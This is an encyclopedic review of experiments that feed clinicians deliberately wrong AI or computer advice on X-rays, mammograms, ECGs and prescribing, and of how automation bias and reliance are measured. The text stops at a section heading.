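# Experiments that give clinicians deliberately wrong AI advice

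## How clinicians are given wrong advice on purpose, and how the harm is measured

Since about 2020, researchers have run experiments that give doctors and other clinicians advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or from what looks like one, and make some of it wrong on purpose. The experiments measure how often clinicians catch the errors and how much worse they do when they miss them.

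Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran an online experiment with 265 physicians from the United States and Canada. Each physician reviewed eight patient cases, each with a chest X-ray, a brief clinical history and a suggested diagnosis. The physician rated the quality of the suggestion and then entered a diagnosis. Some physicians read that the suggestions came from an AI system, others that they came from an experienced radiologist. In fact, human experts had produced all eight suggestions, and two were wrong. These two were planted errors, meaning wrong advice that experimenters create or select to show clinicians.

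These experiments test whether clinicians' review of AI advice works as a safeguard. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* argues that in radiology, as long as the software does not diagnose on its own, its output counts as advice, which a physician can accept or reject. The law also relies on human review. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, note that European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects on a person, and that official guidance asks for a human with the authority and competence to change the decision. If clinicians do not notice bad advice, their review protects patients less than it appears to.

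The harm from wrong AI advice is hard to measure in ordinary practice, because nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong, and the true diagnosis may emerge much later or never. A good system also makes few errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected 736 decisions from 46 physicians who used a real AI assistant on questions with known answers. In only 48 of those decisions, the physician started with the right answer and then received a wrong one from the AI. Researchers who plant errors get more of these cases and know the correct answer to each.

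### Five ways to produce the error

The simplest method is to invent the advice and label it as coming from an AI, as Gaube and colleagues did. This lets experimenters control everything about the error. They can give one physician right advice and another wrong advice on the same X-ray, so that right and wrong advice are matched for case difficulty. They can also change the label while keeping the advice the same, to test whether clinicians defer to AI in particular or to any advice. The weakness is that an expert's idea of a plausible mistake may be quite unlike the mistakes a working system makes.

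Another method is to scramble the output of a working system. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, trained a neural network to sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, with a probability for each. Wherever the right diagnosis had the highest probability, they switched the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest instead. The display stays authentic, but a random switch ignores which lesions resemble each other, so some of the errors may be cruder than any the network would make itself. Researchers can also leave the advice alone and scramble only the explanation, which is whatever the system shows to justify its answer. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases, keeping the recommended insulin doses and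 shuffling the reasons beside them.

Researchers can also train a model badly on purpose. A trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, used models that had learned a false rule, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. One of them gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Errors like this follow a pattern, so clinicians could in principle notice them. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which people can identify, from random errors, which nobody can tell apart from good advice. Reviewing advice case by case helps only when there is some sign of the error. If all of a system's errors were random in this sense, the best policy would be to always follow either the person or the machine, whichever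 is right more often.

Researchers can also build a test from cases that a real AI system got wrong. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses by Physicians* reports an experiment with 16 vignettes, short written patient cases used to test clinical decisions. An AI had listed ten possible diagnoses for each vignette, and eight of the 16 lists lacked the correct one. These errors are real, but their frequency in a test may be artificial. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was right 86% of the time, but chose the test items so that participants saw it fail on half of them. Another drawback is that the cases a model gets wrong may also be hard for people, for the same reasons.

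When the advice comes from a chatbot, experimenters can also write errors into its text. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, took ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic recommendations for six vignettes and inserted deliberate errors into three of them. Unlike a wrong label, a wrong paragraph can include an argument, which gives the reader more to check but also more to be persuaded by. How thoroughly the experimenters rewrite the text matters a great deal, because if they change the diagnosis and leave the old reasoning in place, an attentive reader can spot the mismatch without knowing any medicine.

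With any of these methods, warning clinicians that some advice is wrong would spoil the test, because they would look for mistakes. Chanda and colleagues, who used errors their AI assistant had made on its own, did not say in their invitations that some answers would be wrong. The physicians in the insulin experiment did not know that the explanations were faulty.

### Automation bias, commission and omission

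These experiments look for what is usually called automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, where the clinician acts on wrong advice and, for example, reports a disease that is not there, and errors of omission, where the clinician misses something because the system did not flag it.

Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who is assessing a patient with chest pain. Following the department's guideline, she consults an AI system, which she believes to be more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system estimates a 76% likelihood of condition A, 13% of condition B and 11% of everything else combined. Condition A fits the history and symptoms well enough, so she starts the treatment for it. The patient turns out to have condition E, one of the unlikely ones, for which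 that treatment is very risky.

Under Holm and colleagues' definition, this is an error of commission. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines the term more narrowly, as following wrong advice despite having clinical information that contradicts it. The junior doctor had no clear information of that kind. Most accuracy scores do not distinguish between a clinician who overlooked a visible fracture because the AI did not mention it and one who had no means of knowing better; both count as wrong. Holm and colleagues also argue that people in the junior doctor's position are in most cases not negligent, because the system outperforms them on average. A planted error can show that clinicians follow bad advice, but whether they were unwise to follow it depends on how good the advice normally is.

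Studies of medical images often split accuracy into sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy. False-negative advice fails to flag a disease that is present, which can lead to errors of omission and lower sensitivity. False-positive advice flags a disease that is absent, which can lead to errors of commission and lower specificity.

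A single accuracy figure can hide either effect, especially when disease is rare. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial in which readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while another 1.55 per 1,000 were diagnosed between screening rounds. Sensitivity was therefore 6.4 out of 7.95, or 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5%. A reader who called every woman in the trial healthy would have been right more than 99% of the time while missing every cancer.

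### Comparing clinicians with each other or with themselves

One way to measure harm is to randomly assign some clinicians to receive wrong advice and others to receive right advice or none. In the ChatGPT trial, 22 physicians received recommendations with planted errors and 22 received them unaltered. Each participant sees only one version, so they can't become suspicious by comparing the two. With groups this small, though, chance can easily put more of the strong diagnosticians in one group.

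Having each clinician answer under every condition avoids the problem. It also needs fewer participants, which matters when they are busy specialists. But the order of the cases can affect the results, because people tire or improve as a session goes on, and one glaring error in the advice may put them on guard for the remaining cases.

Many trials combine comparisons between clinicians with comparisons within each clinician. Gaube and colleagues varied the label on the advice between physicians and the accuracy of the advice within each physician. The JAMA trial randomized clinicians to see the AI's explanations or not, and measured each clinician without AI as well. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, every participant judged two vignettes without AI to set a baseline, then six with AI predictions and one with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague. AHRQ,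 the US agency for healthcare research and quality, reports in a summary that each series included three systematically biased vignettes.

### Three comparisons behind "the drop"

Headlines about these trials tend to give one number for the drop in accuracy, but that number can come from any of three different comparisons. Suppose clinicians get 70% of cases right without AI advice (their unaided accuracy), 85% when the advice is right, and 50% when it is wrong.

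| Comparison | Illustrative figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice against right advice | 50% against 85% | Drop of 35 points |
| Wrong advice against no advice | 50% against 70% | Drop of 20 points |
| Before against after, wrong-advice cases only | 70%, then 50% | Drop of 20 points |
| Before against after, all cases, a quarter of the advice wrong | 70%, then 76.25% | Rise of 6.25 points |

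The 35-point figure is the largest because it combines the 20 points that clinicians lose relative to working alone with the 15 points they would have gained from good advice. Gaube and colleagues report this type of difference, since all of their physicians received advice. It shows how much performance depends on the AI being right, but not whether clinicians do worse with a faulty AI than with no AI.

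To test whether wrong advice is worse than no advice, a study has to compare it with unaided work, as the JAMA trial did. In that trial, biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%, while accurate models without explanations raised it by 2.9 points. Comparing the biased models with the accurate ones would give a drop of 14.2 points from the same data.

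In a before-and-after comparison, the clinician answers, sees the advice and answers again. Tschandl and colleagues and Chanda and colleagues used this method. It shows when an individual clinician changes an answer, which the other two methods cannot. In the table it gives the same 20 points as the comparison with no advice, but in a real trial the two results could differ. Clinicians who have just committed to an answer may resist the AI's advice more than those who see the advice first. A second look may also change an answer by itself, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reconsidering.

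The last row of the table is a weighted average. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, clinicians score 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 50% = 76.25%, which is still better than they do alone, though a large enough share of wrong advice would erase the gain. A trial can therefore show both that AI improved accuracy overall and that wrong AI advice did serious damage among the same clinicians. Averaging can also make the harm look smaller. Suppose one group of clinicians receives wrong advice in half of its cases, another receives only correct advice, and the researchers publish a single score for each group. The scores are 67.5% and 85%, a difference of 17.5 points, even though accuracy is 35 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice.

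Which comparison is fair depends on how the wrong advice was produced. Wrong-advice and right-advice cases are equally hard on average when experimenters assign wrong advice at random, but not when they rely on a real system's failures. For example, suppose clinicians working alone get 75% of the cases that the AI solves and 55% of the cases that it fails. If they see the AI's answers and ignore them all, their accuracy will still be 20 percentage points lower on the wrong-advice cases. To correct for this, experimenters can have clinicians answer the same hard cases without AI. The experiment with the 16 vignettes did so by randomly assigning half of its 22 physicians to work without the AI's list.

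### Two rates of reliance

Accuracy adds up the answers that the AI repaired and the answers that it ruined. To count them separately, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates, both of which require a recorded first answer:

$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{initially wrong answers corrected when the AI is right}}{\text{all initially wrong answers when the AI is right}}$$

$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{initially right answers kept when the AI is wrong}}{\text{all initially right answers when the AI is wrong}}$$

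Each rate runs from 0 to 1, and an ideal clinician scores 1 on both. A clinician who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while one who always ignores it scores 0 and 1.

Both formulas leave out cases in which the AI agrees with the clinician's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because it is impossible to tell from agreement whether the clinician relied on the AI or on their own judgment. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which adopts the two rates, also lists a simpler measure, the agreement fraction, which is the share of all decisions that match the system's. A clinician who would have given the same answers without the AI still scores high on it. The switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer, avoids this problem but ignores whether the system was right.

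The illustrative clinicians initially get 30 of 100 cases wrong. Right advice raises their score from 70 to 85, so it corrects 15 of the 30 errors, and relative AI reliance is 50%. Wrong advice lowers their score from 70 to 50, so they keep 50 of their 70 right answers, and relative self-reliance is about 71%. These calculations assume that clinicians never abandon a right answer that the AI has confirmed, and never switch from a wrong answer to the right one after wrong advice. Under the same assumptions, accuracy with wrong advice equals unaided accuracy multiplied by relative self-reliance.

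That product complicates comparisons of experts with beginners. If an expert is 90% accurate unaided and a beginner 50%, and both keep 71% of their right answers under wrong advice, the expert's accuracy falls by about 26 points and the beginner's by about 14. The expert seems more gullible, but the drop is larger only because the expert had more right answers to lose.

Chanda and colleagues measured a relative AI reliance of 64.3% and a relative self-reliance of 64.6% in physicians. The physicians therefore gave up roughly a third of their right answers when the AI wrongly contradicted them, even though their accuracy over all cases, the study's main result, rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The self-reliance rate is imprecise because it is based on only 48 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%.

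The two rates can also move separately. The hotel-review experiment recruited 200 participants from an online platform, and they had no clinical role. Explanations raised their relative AI reliance from about 30% to 39% and left their relative self-reliance close to 70%. Recording only how often people followed the AI would have shown more reliance, but not whether they were following more correct advice or more wrong advice.

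Researchers have not settled on these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, finds that work on their validity across domains and on consensus about them remains limited. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical foundation and can lead to contradictions. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and compares that person with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. This separates the loss from following recommendations too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell good signals from bad ones. The junior doctor with the chest-pain patient, for example, may have trusted the system about as much as its record deserved and still had no way to see that this answer was wrong.

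In addition to their two rates, Schemmer and colleagues give an overall test, which counts reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. The illustrative clinicians pass this test because they are right 70% of the time alone, the AI is right 75% of the time alone, and together they reach 76.25%. But when the AI is wrong, the clinicians still abandon two in every seven of their right answers.

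## Experiments with electrocardiogram readers, mammogram markers and prescribing alerts before 2020

Researchers were measuring how wrong computer advice affects clinicians well before the current generation of AI. The idea of automation bias came from aviation research, as Sánchez notes. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), cites one aviation study with an omission error rate of 55% and no commission errors, and two others in which commission errors were more common. The early experiments in medicine used software that reads electrocardiograms, software that marks mammograms, and alerts in prescribing systems.

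### Computer readings of electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and most modern machines give a diagnosis with the trace. In 1995 Hillson gave participants ten vignettes with ECGs, and half of the participants also received the computer's report. By Goddard's count, those who saw a wrong report made wrong decisions 55 times out of 63, compared with 40 out of 57 for those who saw the same traces without a report.

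In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (2003), Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti had 30 physicians read ECGs with or without the computer's interpretation. According to Goddard, the physicians were wrong in 93 of 180 readings when they saw a wrong interpretation and in 78 of 180 when they saw none, so accuracy fell from about 57% to 48%. On these counts alone, chance could explain the difference. The physicians agreed with the wrong interpretation more often when they could see it. But they made many of the same mistakes unaided, so anyone who counted only the errors made after wrong advice would have attributed all 93 to the computer.

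Wrong advice can also change the treatment a doctor recommends without changing the diagnosis. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents, who are doctors in specialist training, read a single ECG. Some of them also saw a false computer report of acute ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The report had no detectable effect on how they interpreted the trace, but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of those who did not. Among residents who had themselves read the trace as ischemia, 54% of those who saw the report recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who did not. The false report may have made them surer of a conclusion they had reached anyway.

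*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) used planted errors, as many later AI experiments did. Fifteen junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties read 100 ECGs in three phases, first with no computer diagnosis, then with one, and then with four of which one was right. The experimenters had made half of the single diagnoses wrong. Computer diagnoses raised accuracy overall, but the wrong ones lowered it substantially, and the fellows' confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* found the same problem outside experiments, in a Swedish region where 12 patients received unnecessary anticoagulant treatment because of false computer readings that doctors had not corrected.

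### Mammograms with missing marks

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software uses pattern recognition to mark suspicious areas on medical images. In breast screening, the human reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. An early product, R2 ImageChecker, marked around 90% of cancers but placed an average of two marks per case. Most CAD marks are false alarms, and *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of them. US rules require radiologists to read the images before looking at the marks and forbid them to dismiss a finding because CAD did not mark it.

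Evidence on whether CAD helps has been mixed. The same study found that it increased the number of cancers detected by 19.5%. But Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* reports that a study of more than 222,000 women found more false positives and no clear improvement in detection. In a British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases, ImageChecker had no significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes a later analysis of that trial, which found helpful and harmful effects that depended on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case.

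The British trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to show how readers respond to its failures. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, therefore built a new set of 60 cases. Thirty had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those. It had placed no marks on nine of them and had marked only the wrong places on the other 11. These were the software's own errors, but the researchers had made them much more frequent. They kept the set similar to the earlier ones in other ways so that readers would not notice the increase.

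Twenty readers from the trial examined the new set with CAD. Their average sensitivity was 52%, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial. The low result could mean either that the software had misled the readers or that the cancers were unusually hard to see. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, but to distinguish between these explanations they recruited 19 other readers, who examined the same films without CAD and had a sensitivity of 68%.

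| How the software had marked the cancer | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right place (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% | 9 points |
| Only in the wrong place (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% | 13 points |
| No marks at all (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% | 25 points |

Six experienced readers reviewed the 30 cancers with their locations revealed, and the researchers concluded from these reviews that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram. Without those six, sensitivity was still significantly lower with CAD (61%) than without it (73%).

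A weakness of the study is that the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The CAD group had 12 radiologists and the other group had six, so a shortage of radiologists does not explain the CAD group's lower score. But the CAD group also caught somewhat fewer of the correctly marked cancers and recalled somewhat fewer healthy women, though neither difference was significant. Its members may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance would affect borderline cancers most, so it could account for part of the 25-point gap.

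### Why an absent mark reassures

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers had learned to treat an unmarked film as a healthy one. Invented but plausible screening figures show why that would be tempting. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, the software marks nine cancers in ten, and a third of healthy films carry no mark, then about 331 healthy films and about one film with cancer will be unmarked. The chance of cancer is roughly 1 in 400 for an unmarked film, compared with 1 in 125 for all films. For a marked film it is about 1 in 93, hardly higher than average. The absence of a mark is therefore much more informative than a mark, although the designers meant the marks to be the useful part.

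The readers had good reason to expect this from the trial, where each set of 60 cases had contained only one or two cancers with no marks. The new set had nine, and nobody had told them about the increase. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful than in the trial.

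The absence of a mark can also help readers. Those in the trial who were unsure about a healthy case when reading without CAD tended to move closer to the right decision when they used it. Alberdi and colleagues therefore ask whether relying on absent marks is a mistake, since a reader who gets many false alarms may save effort and make few errors that way. The answer depends on how many cancers CAD leaves unmarked in practice, which cannot be estimated from a test set with an unusually high share of unmarked cancers.

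An absent mark could lead to a missed cancer in two ways. The reader might stop searching before seeing the cancer, or might see something ambiguous and decide that it is harmless because the software has not marked it. In the second case the reader is using CAD to judge abnormalities, although its designers built it only to find them. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a later laboratory study, offers some support for an effect on judgment. In one experiment, participants more often mistook cancers for benign masses when a CAD cue was wrong, but the effect did not appear in all of that laboratory's experiments. Recall decisions alone cannot show whether a reader overlooked a cancer or misjudged it, which is one reason for the interest in a 2026 study that tracked the eyes of mammogram readers.

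### Prescribing with wrong and missing alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports a more tightly controlled experiment with 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study. Each student prescribed medicines for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. One medicine in each scenario was dangerous for the patient. A clinical pharmacist rated five of the nine possible prescribing errors serious and one potentially lethal. In a third of the scenarios the system gave no alerts, and the students knew this. In another third, it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. In the rest, it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead.

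The researchers randomly assigned scenarios to conditions, so differences in difficulty could not produce the result. They separately counted students' errors of omission (prescribing the dangerous medicine) and errors of commission (withholding the safe medicine).

| Alerts | Dangerous medicine missed | Safe medicine withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Right | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

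With wrong alerts, students made more omission errors than commission errors, mainly because they missed about half of the dangerous medicines even with no alerts. The faulty system raised the omission error rate by 29 percentage points and the commission error rate by 57. However, the 29 points may not be the effect of a missing alert alone, because the system always paired a missing alert with a false one. A student who had just dealt with the false alert may have believed that the scenario's only problem was solved and stopped looking. In the mammogram study, where the two faults occurred on different cancers, the gap was larger for cancers with no marks than for those with marks in the wrong place.

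The instructions told these students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always consult the built-in drug reference, which was available from the alert itself. The effect was still very large, but it is unclear how much the warning helped because there was no unwarned group for comparison.

Adding the two error rates gives about 0.57 errors per scenario with no alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with incorrect ones. At those rates, an alert system could be wrong in about one scenario in three before the students would do better without it, assuming they behaved the same way whatever the system's record. This estimate treats withholding a safe medicine as equal in seriousness to giving a dangerous one, which is often untrue.

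Lyell and colleagues also expected interruptions and longer medicine lists to increase automation bias, but found no effect of either. The longer lists may not have made the task harder, since students without alerts missed about as many dangerous medicines on long lists as on short ones. The students also had little prescribing experience, and their mistakes could not harm real patients.

### How often a right answer became a wrong one

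*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) is a systematic review of the earlier evidence. It covers 74 papers, selected from 13,821, on healthcare, aviation and human–computer interaction. In a thesis that gives the details, Goddard considers the clearest sign of automation bias to be a clinician changing a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the computer. Four healthcare studies recorded this, in 6% of cases (Friedman, 1999), 7% (Westbrook, 2005), 8% (Berner, 2003) and 11% (McKibbon, 2006).

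Those percentages look small partly because they are shares of all cases, including the ones that clinicians already had wrong. In Westbrook's study, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before using the system and 50% afterwards. If they changed a right answer to a wrong one on 7% of all questions, they lost roughly a quarter of their original right answers. These studies also did not control how often the computer was wrong, so a low figure could mean that clinicians resisted bad advice or that they seldom received any.

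Goddard compared wrong advice with no advice by pooling four experiments: Hillson's, Tsai's, the 2009 study of residents, and a 2006 study of nurses checking drug infusion orders. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the analysis treats decisions as independent even when the same person made more than one. The 105 residents, for example, contribute 210 observations.

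The review listed experience, trust, confidence, workload, time pressure and display design among the factors that might affect automation bias. Much of the evidence was mixed. People new to a task tended to make more automation errors, but in one study they also gained the most from the computer's help. Clinicians accepted advice more readily when they doubted their own diagnosis. Two studies found that holding people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias, but in another, only people who already felt accountable made fewer errors. Berner's study found that clinicians were more likely to follow wrong advice when it appeared prominently on the screen.

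### What the older tools left untested

By 2017 there was good experimental evidence that a faulty computer could make clinicians less accurate than no computer, even if the tool helped them on average. There was much less evidence on expertise. The most tightly controlled prescribing experiment used students, and the mammogram study, which used working readers, had no random assignment. Goddard found few experiments designed to study wrong advice, and in those the computer's reliability was rarely stated.

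The main clinical experiments did not test whether giving a reason for the advice helps people notice that it is wrong. The CAD marks on mammograms came with no reason. Every prescribing alert described the supposed problem, so the researchers could not compare alerts with and without a description. The wider review had found one study in which people relied on a system more appropriately when they knew how it reasoned, and another in which it helped when the system updated its stated confidence with each piece of advice.

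CAD software showed readers marks but no probabilities, so a lump it had narrowly failed to mark looked the same as tissue it had classed as normal. With a probability for each area, a reader could have looked again at the lump and moved on from the normal tissue.

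## Invented advice on X-rays and mammograms, given to experts and beginners

The experiments with older software left it unclear whether expertise helps clinicians resist wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues gave the same chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such X-rays but have less training in reading them. For each physician, two of the eight cases, chosen at random, came with wrong advice. The researchers made most of the advice correct because they expected any system in real use to be right most of the time.

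The advice for each case consisted of findings and a diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, the researchers supplied findings that matched it, so physicians could not spot the error just by comparing the two. Six other radiologists checked that all the advice was plausible. Some cases tested known blind spots on chest X-rays, such as the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs. The physicians could enlarge and adjust the images in a medical viewer, but the researchers told them to expect a session of only 10 to 15 minutes.

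### What the accuracy gap measures

Accuracy was 40.10 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice for the radiologists, and 37.53 points higher for the other physicians. By this measure, expertise did not protect against wrong advice. But no physician read the X-rays without advice, so both differences combine the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice.

The scoring also makes the gap hard to interpret, because the gap measures how readily physicians agreed with advice rather than how well they could tell good advice from bad. Physicians either agreed with the suggested diagnosis, agreed with a slight modification, or disagreed and entered their own diagnosis. The researchers counted any disagreement with wrong advice as a correct answer, whatever the physician entered instead. Someone who agreed with 70% of the suggestions at random would score 70%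 with right advice and 30% with wrong advice, a gap of 40 points. Someone who tossed a coin each time would have no gap, and neither would someone who judged every suggestion perfectly.

Other results in the paper allow a better comparison. Among the radiologists, 28.26% rejected both wrong suggestions and 27.54% accepted both. Among the internal and emergency physicians, 17.32% rejected both and 41.73% accepted both. The rest accepted one and rejected one. These shares give how often each group agreed with wrong advice, and adding each group's accuracy gap to that rate gives its approximate rate of agreement with right advice.

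| Group | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90% | 50% | 41 points |
| Internal and emergency physicians | 75% | 62% | 13 points |

The radiologists were much better at telling right advice from wrong, although they still accepted half of the wrong suggestions. Across all eight cases, they scored about 80%, and the internal and emergency medicine physicians scored about 66%. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 75%, which is higher than the second group's average.

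### Two wrong cases per physician

Gaube and colleagues stress how much individual physicians varied, and call those who accepted every wrong suggestion "susceptible", but each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. If all the radiologists were equally likely to reject a wrong suggestion, at the group's average rate of about 50%, then by chance alone about 25% would reject both and 25% would accept both, only slightly below the 28% observed in each case. By the same calculation, 14% of the other physicians would reject both and 39% would accept both, compared with 17% and 42% observed.

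The results are therefore weak evidence that some doctors are consistently gullible and others consistently critical. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years of practice and attitudes to AI, significantly predicted who was susceptible. Finding such doctors, if they exist, would require giving each participant many more wrong suggestions.

### The same advice from an AI and from a radiologist

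The experiment varied the label on the advice, which named either CHEST-AI, a "well-trained, deep-learning-based" model, or Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as having performed on par with experts. Each physician saw only one label, because the researchers worried that someone who saw both would adjust their ratings to fit their existing views on AI.

The label did not significantly affect accuracy in either group (p = 0.18 for radiologists and 0.08 for internal and emergency physicians) or change the effect of wrong advice. A small effect remains possible, especially in the second group. Sánchez takes the result to mean that over-reliance reflects how clinicians take advice when they are uncertain and is not specific to machines.

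The physicians rated the advice on seven-point scales for agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the source again. Radiologists rated it about half a point lower when they believed it came from an AI, while the other physicians showed no significant difference. The radiologists' lower opinion of the AI did not make them more accurate. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference may have been too small to influence decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought. In either case, surveying doctors about their trust in AI would be a poor way to predict how often they follow it.

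The comparison covers only advisers with equal reputations. The label could matter more if a hospital introduced a system as better than its own specialists, or if doctors had heard that it makes silly mistakes. The physicians also took part before chatbots had made AI advice familiar.

### Mammograms and the BI-RADS scale

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), the standard scale for reporting breast images. The category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* explains. Women in categories 1 (nothing to report) and 2 (benign finding) normally return to routine screening, those in category 3 (probably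 benign) have another scan after a short interval, and those in categories 4 (suspicious) and 5 (very likely to be cancer) usually have a biopsy.

The consequences of a one-category difference between readings therefore vary. Confusing categories 1 and 2 rarely matters to the patient, but moving from 3 to 4 can turn a wait of some months into a biopsy. A score based on the exact category counts each as one error.

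Each radiologist read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, which also displayed a heat map. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the study's results with details of the groups from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Average mammography experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Gap |
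|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience made little difference to accuracy when the suggestions were right but a large difference when they were wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists chose the wrong category in more than half of the cases with wrong advice, which surprised the lead author, according to RSNA. The moderately experienced group had spent only about a year on mammography, so the study mainly compares 22 relative beginners with five experts.

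As in the X-ray experiment, nobody worked without advice, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Knowing how each group performed without advice could change the conclusion about experience. Suppose the beginners would have been right 40% of the time on their own and the experts 70%. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered the beginners' accuracy by about 20 points and the experts' by about 25, even though the beginners' gap in the table is much larger. The experts would still have kept a larger share of their right answers, roughly 65% compared with 50%. Other baselines could change which group lost more.

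Accuracy also does not measure how often the radiologists adopted the wrong suggestion, since they could choose a different wrong category. The researchers therefore calculated a separate score for bias towards the suggestion. When the suggested category was too high, the average score was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Following suggestions that are too high could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

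### Why the beginners trusted the system

The inexperienced radiologists gave the system a median score of 9 out of 10 for accuracy and their own mammogram reading 2 out of 10, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Anyone who believed both scores would be sensible to follow the system in most disagreements. The radiologists overrated the system, which was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms (76%), but the experiment encouraged them to. The system was right on the first ten cases, and someone with no prior opinion of it could reasonably have estimated its accuracy at around 90% from those. Its error rate then rose to 30%, and nobody told the participants.

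The researchers worry that the same could happen in hospitals, where radiologists who come to trust a system may "stop critically engaging with the AI results" (Health Imaging, *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*). The experiment cannot confirm that the ten correct suggestions had this effect, because every participant saw them. Testing this would have required a comparison group that saw wrong suggestions from the start.

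Sánchez points out that the AI erred far more often than systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. He concludes that the study shows wrong advice can sway radiologists, but not how much it would do so in routine screening. The difference between beginners and experts may also depend on the test. In a 2026 experiment with six breast radiologists, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the least experienced pair followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0%.

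### Breast cases with the findings already described

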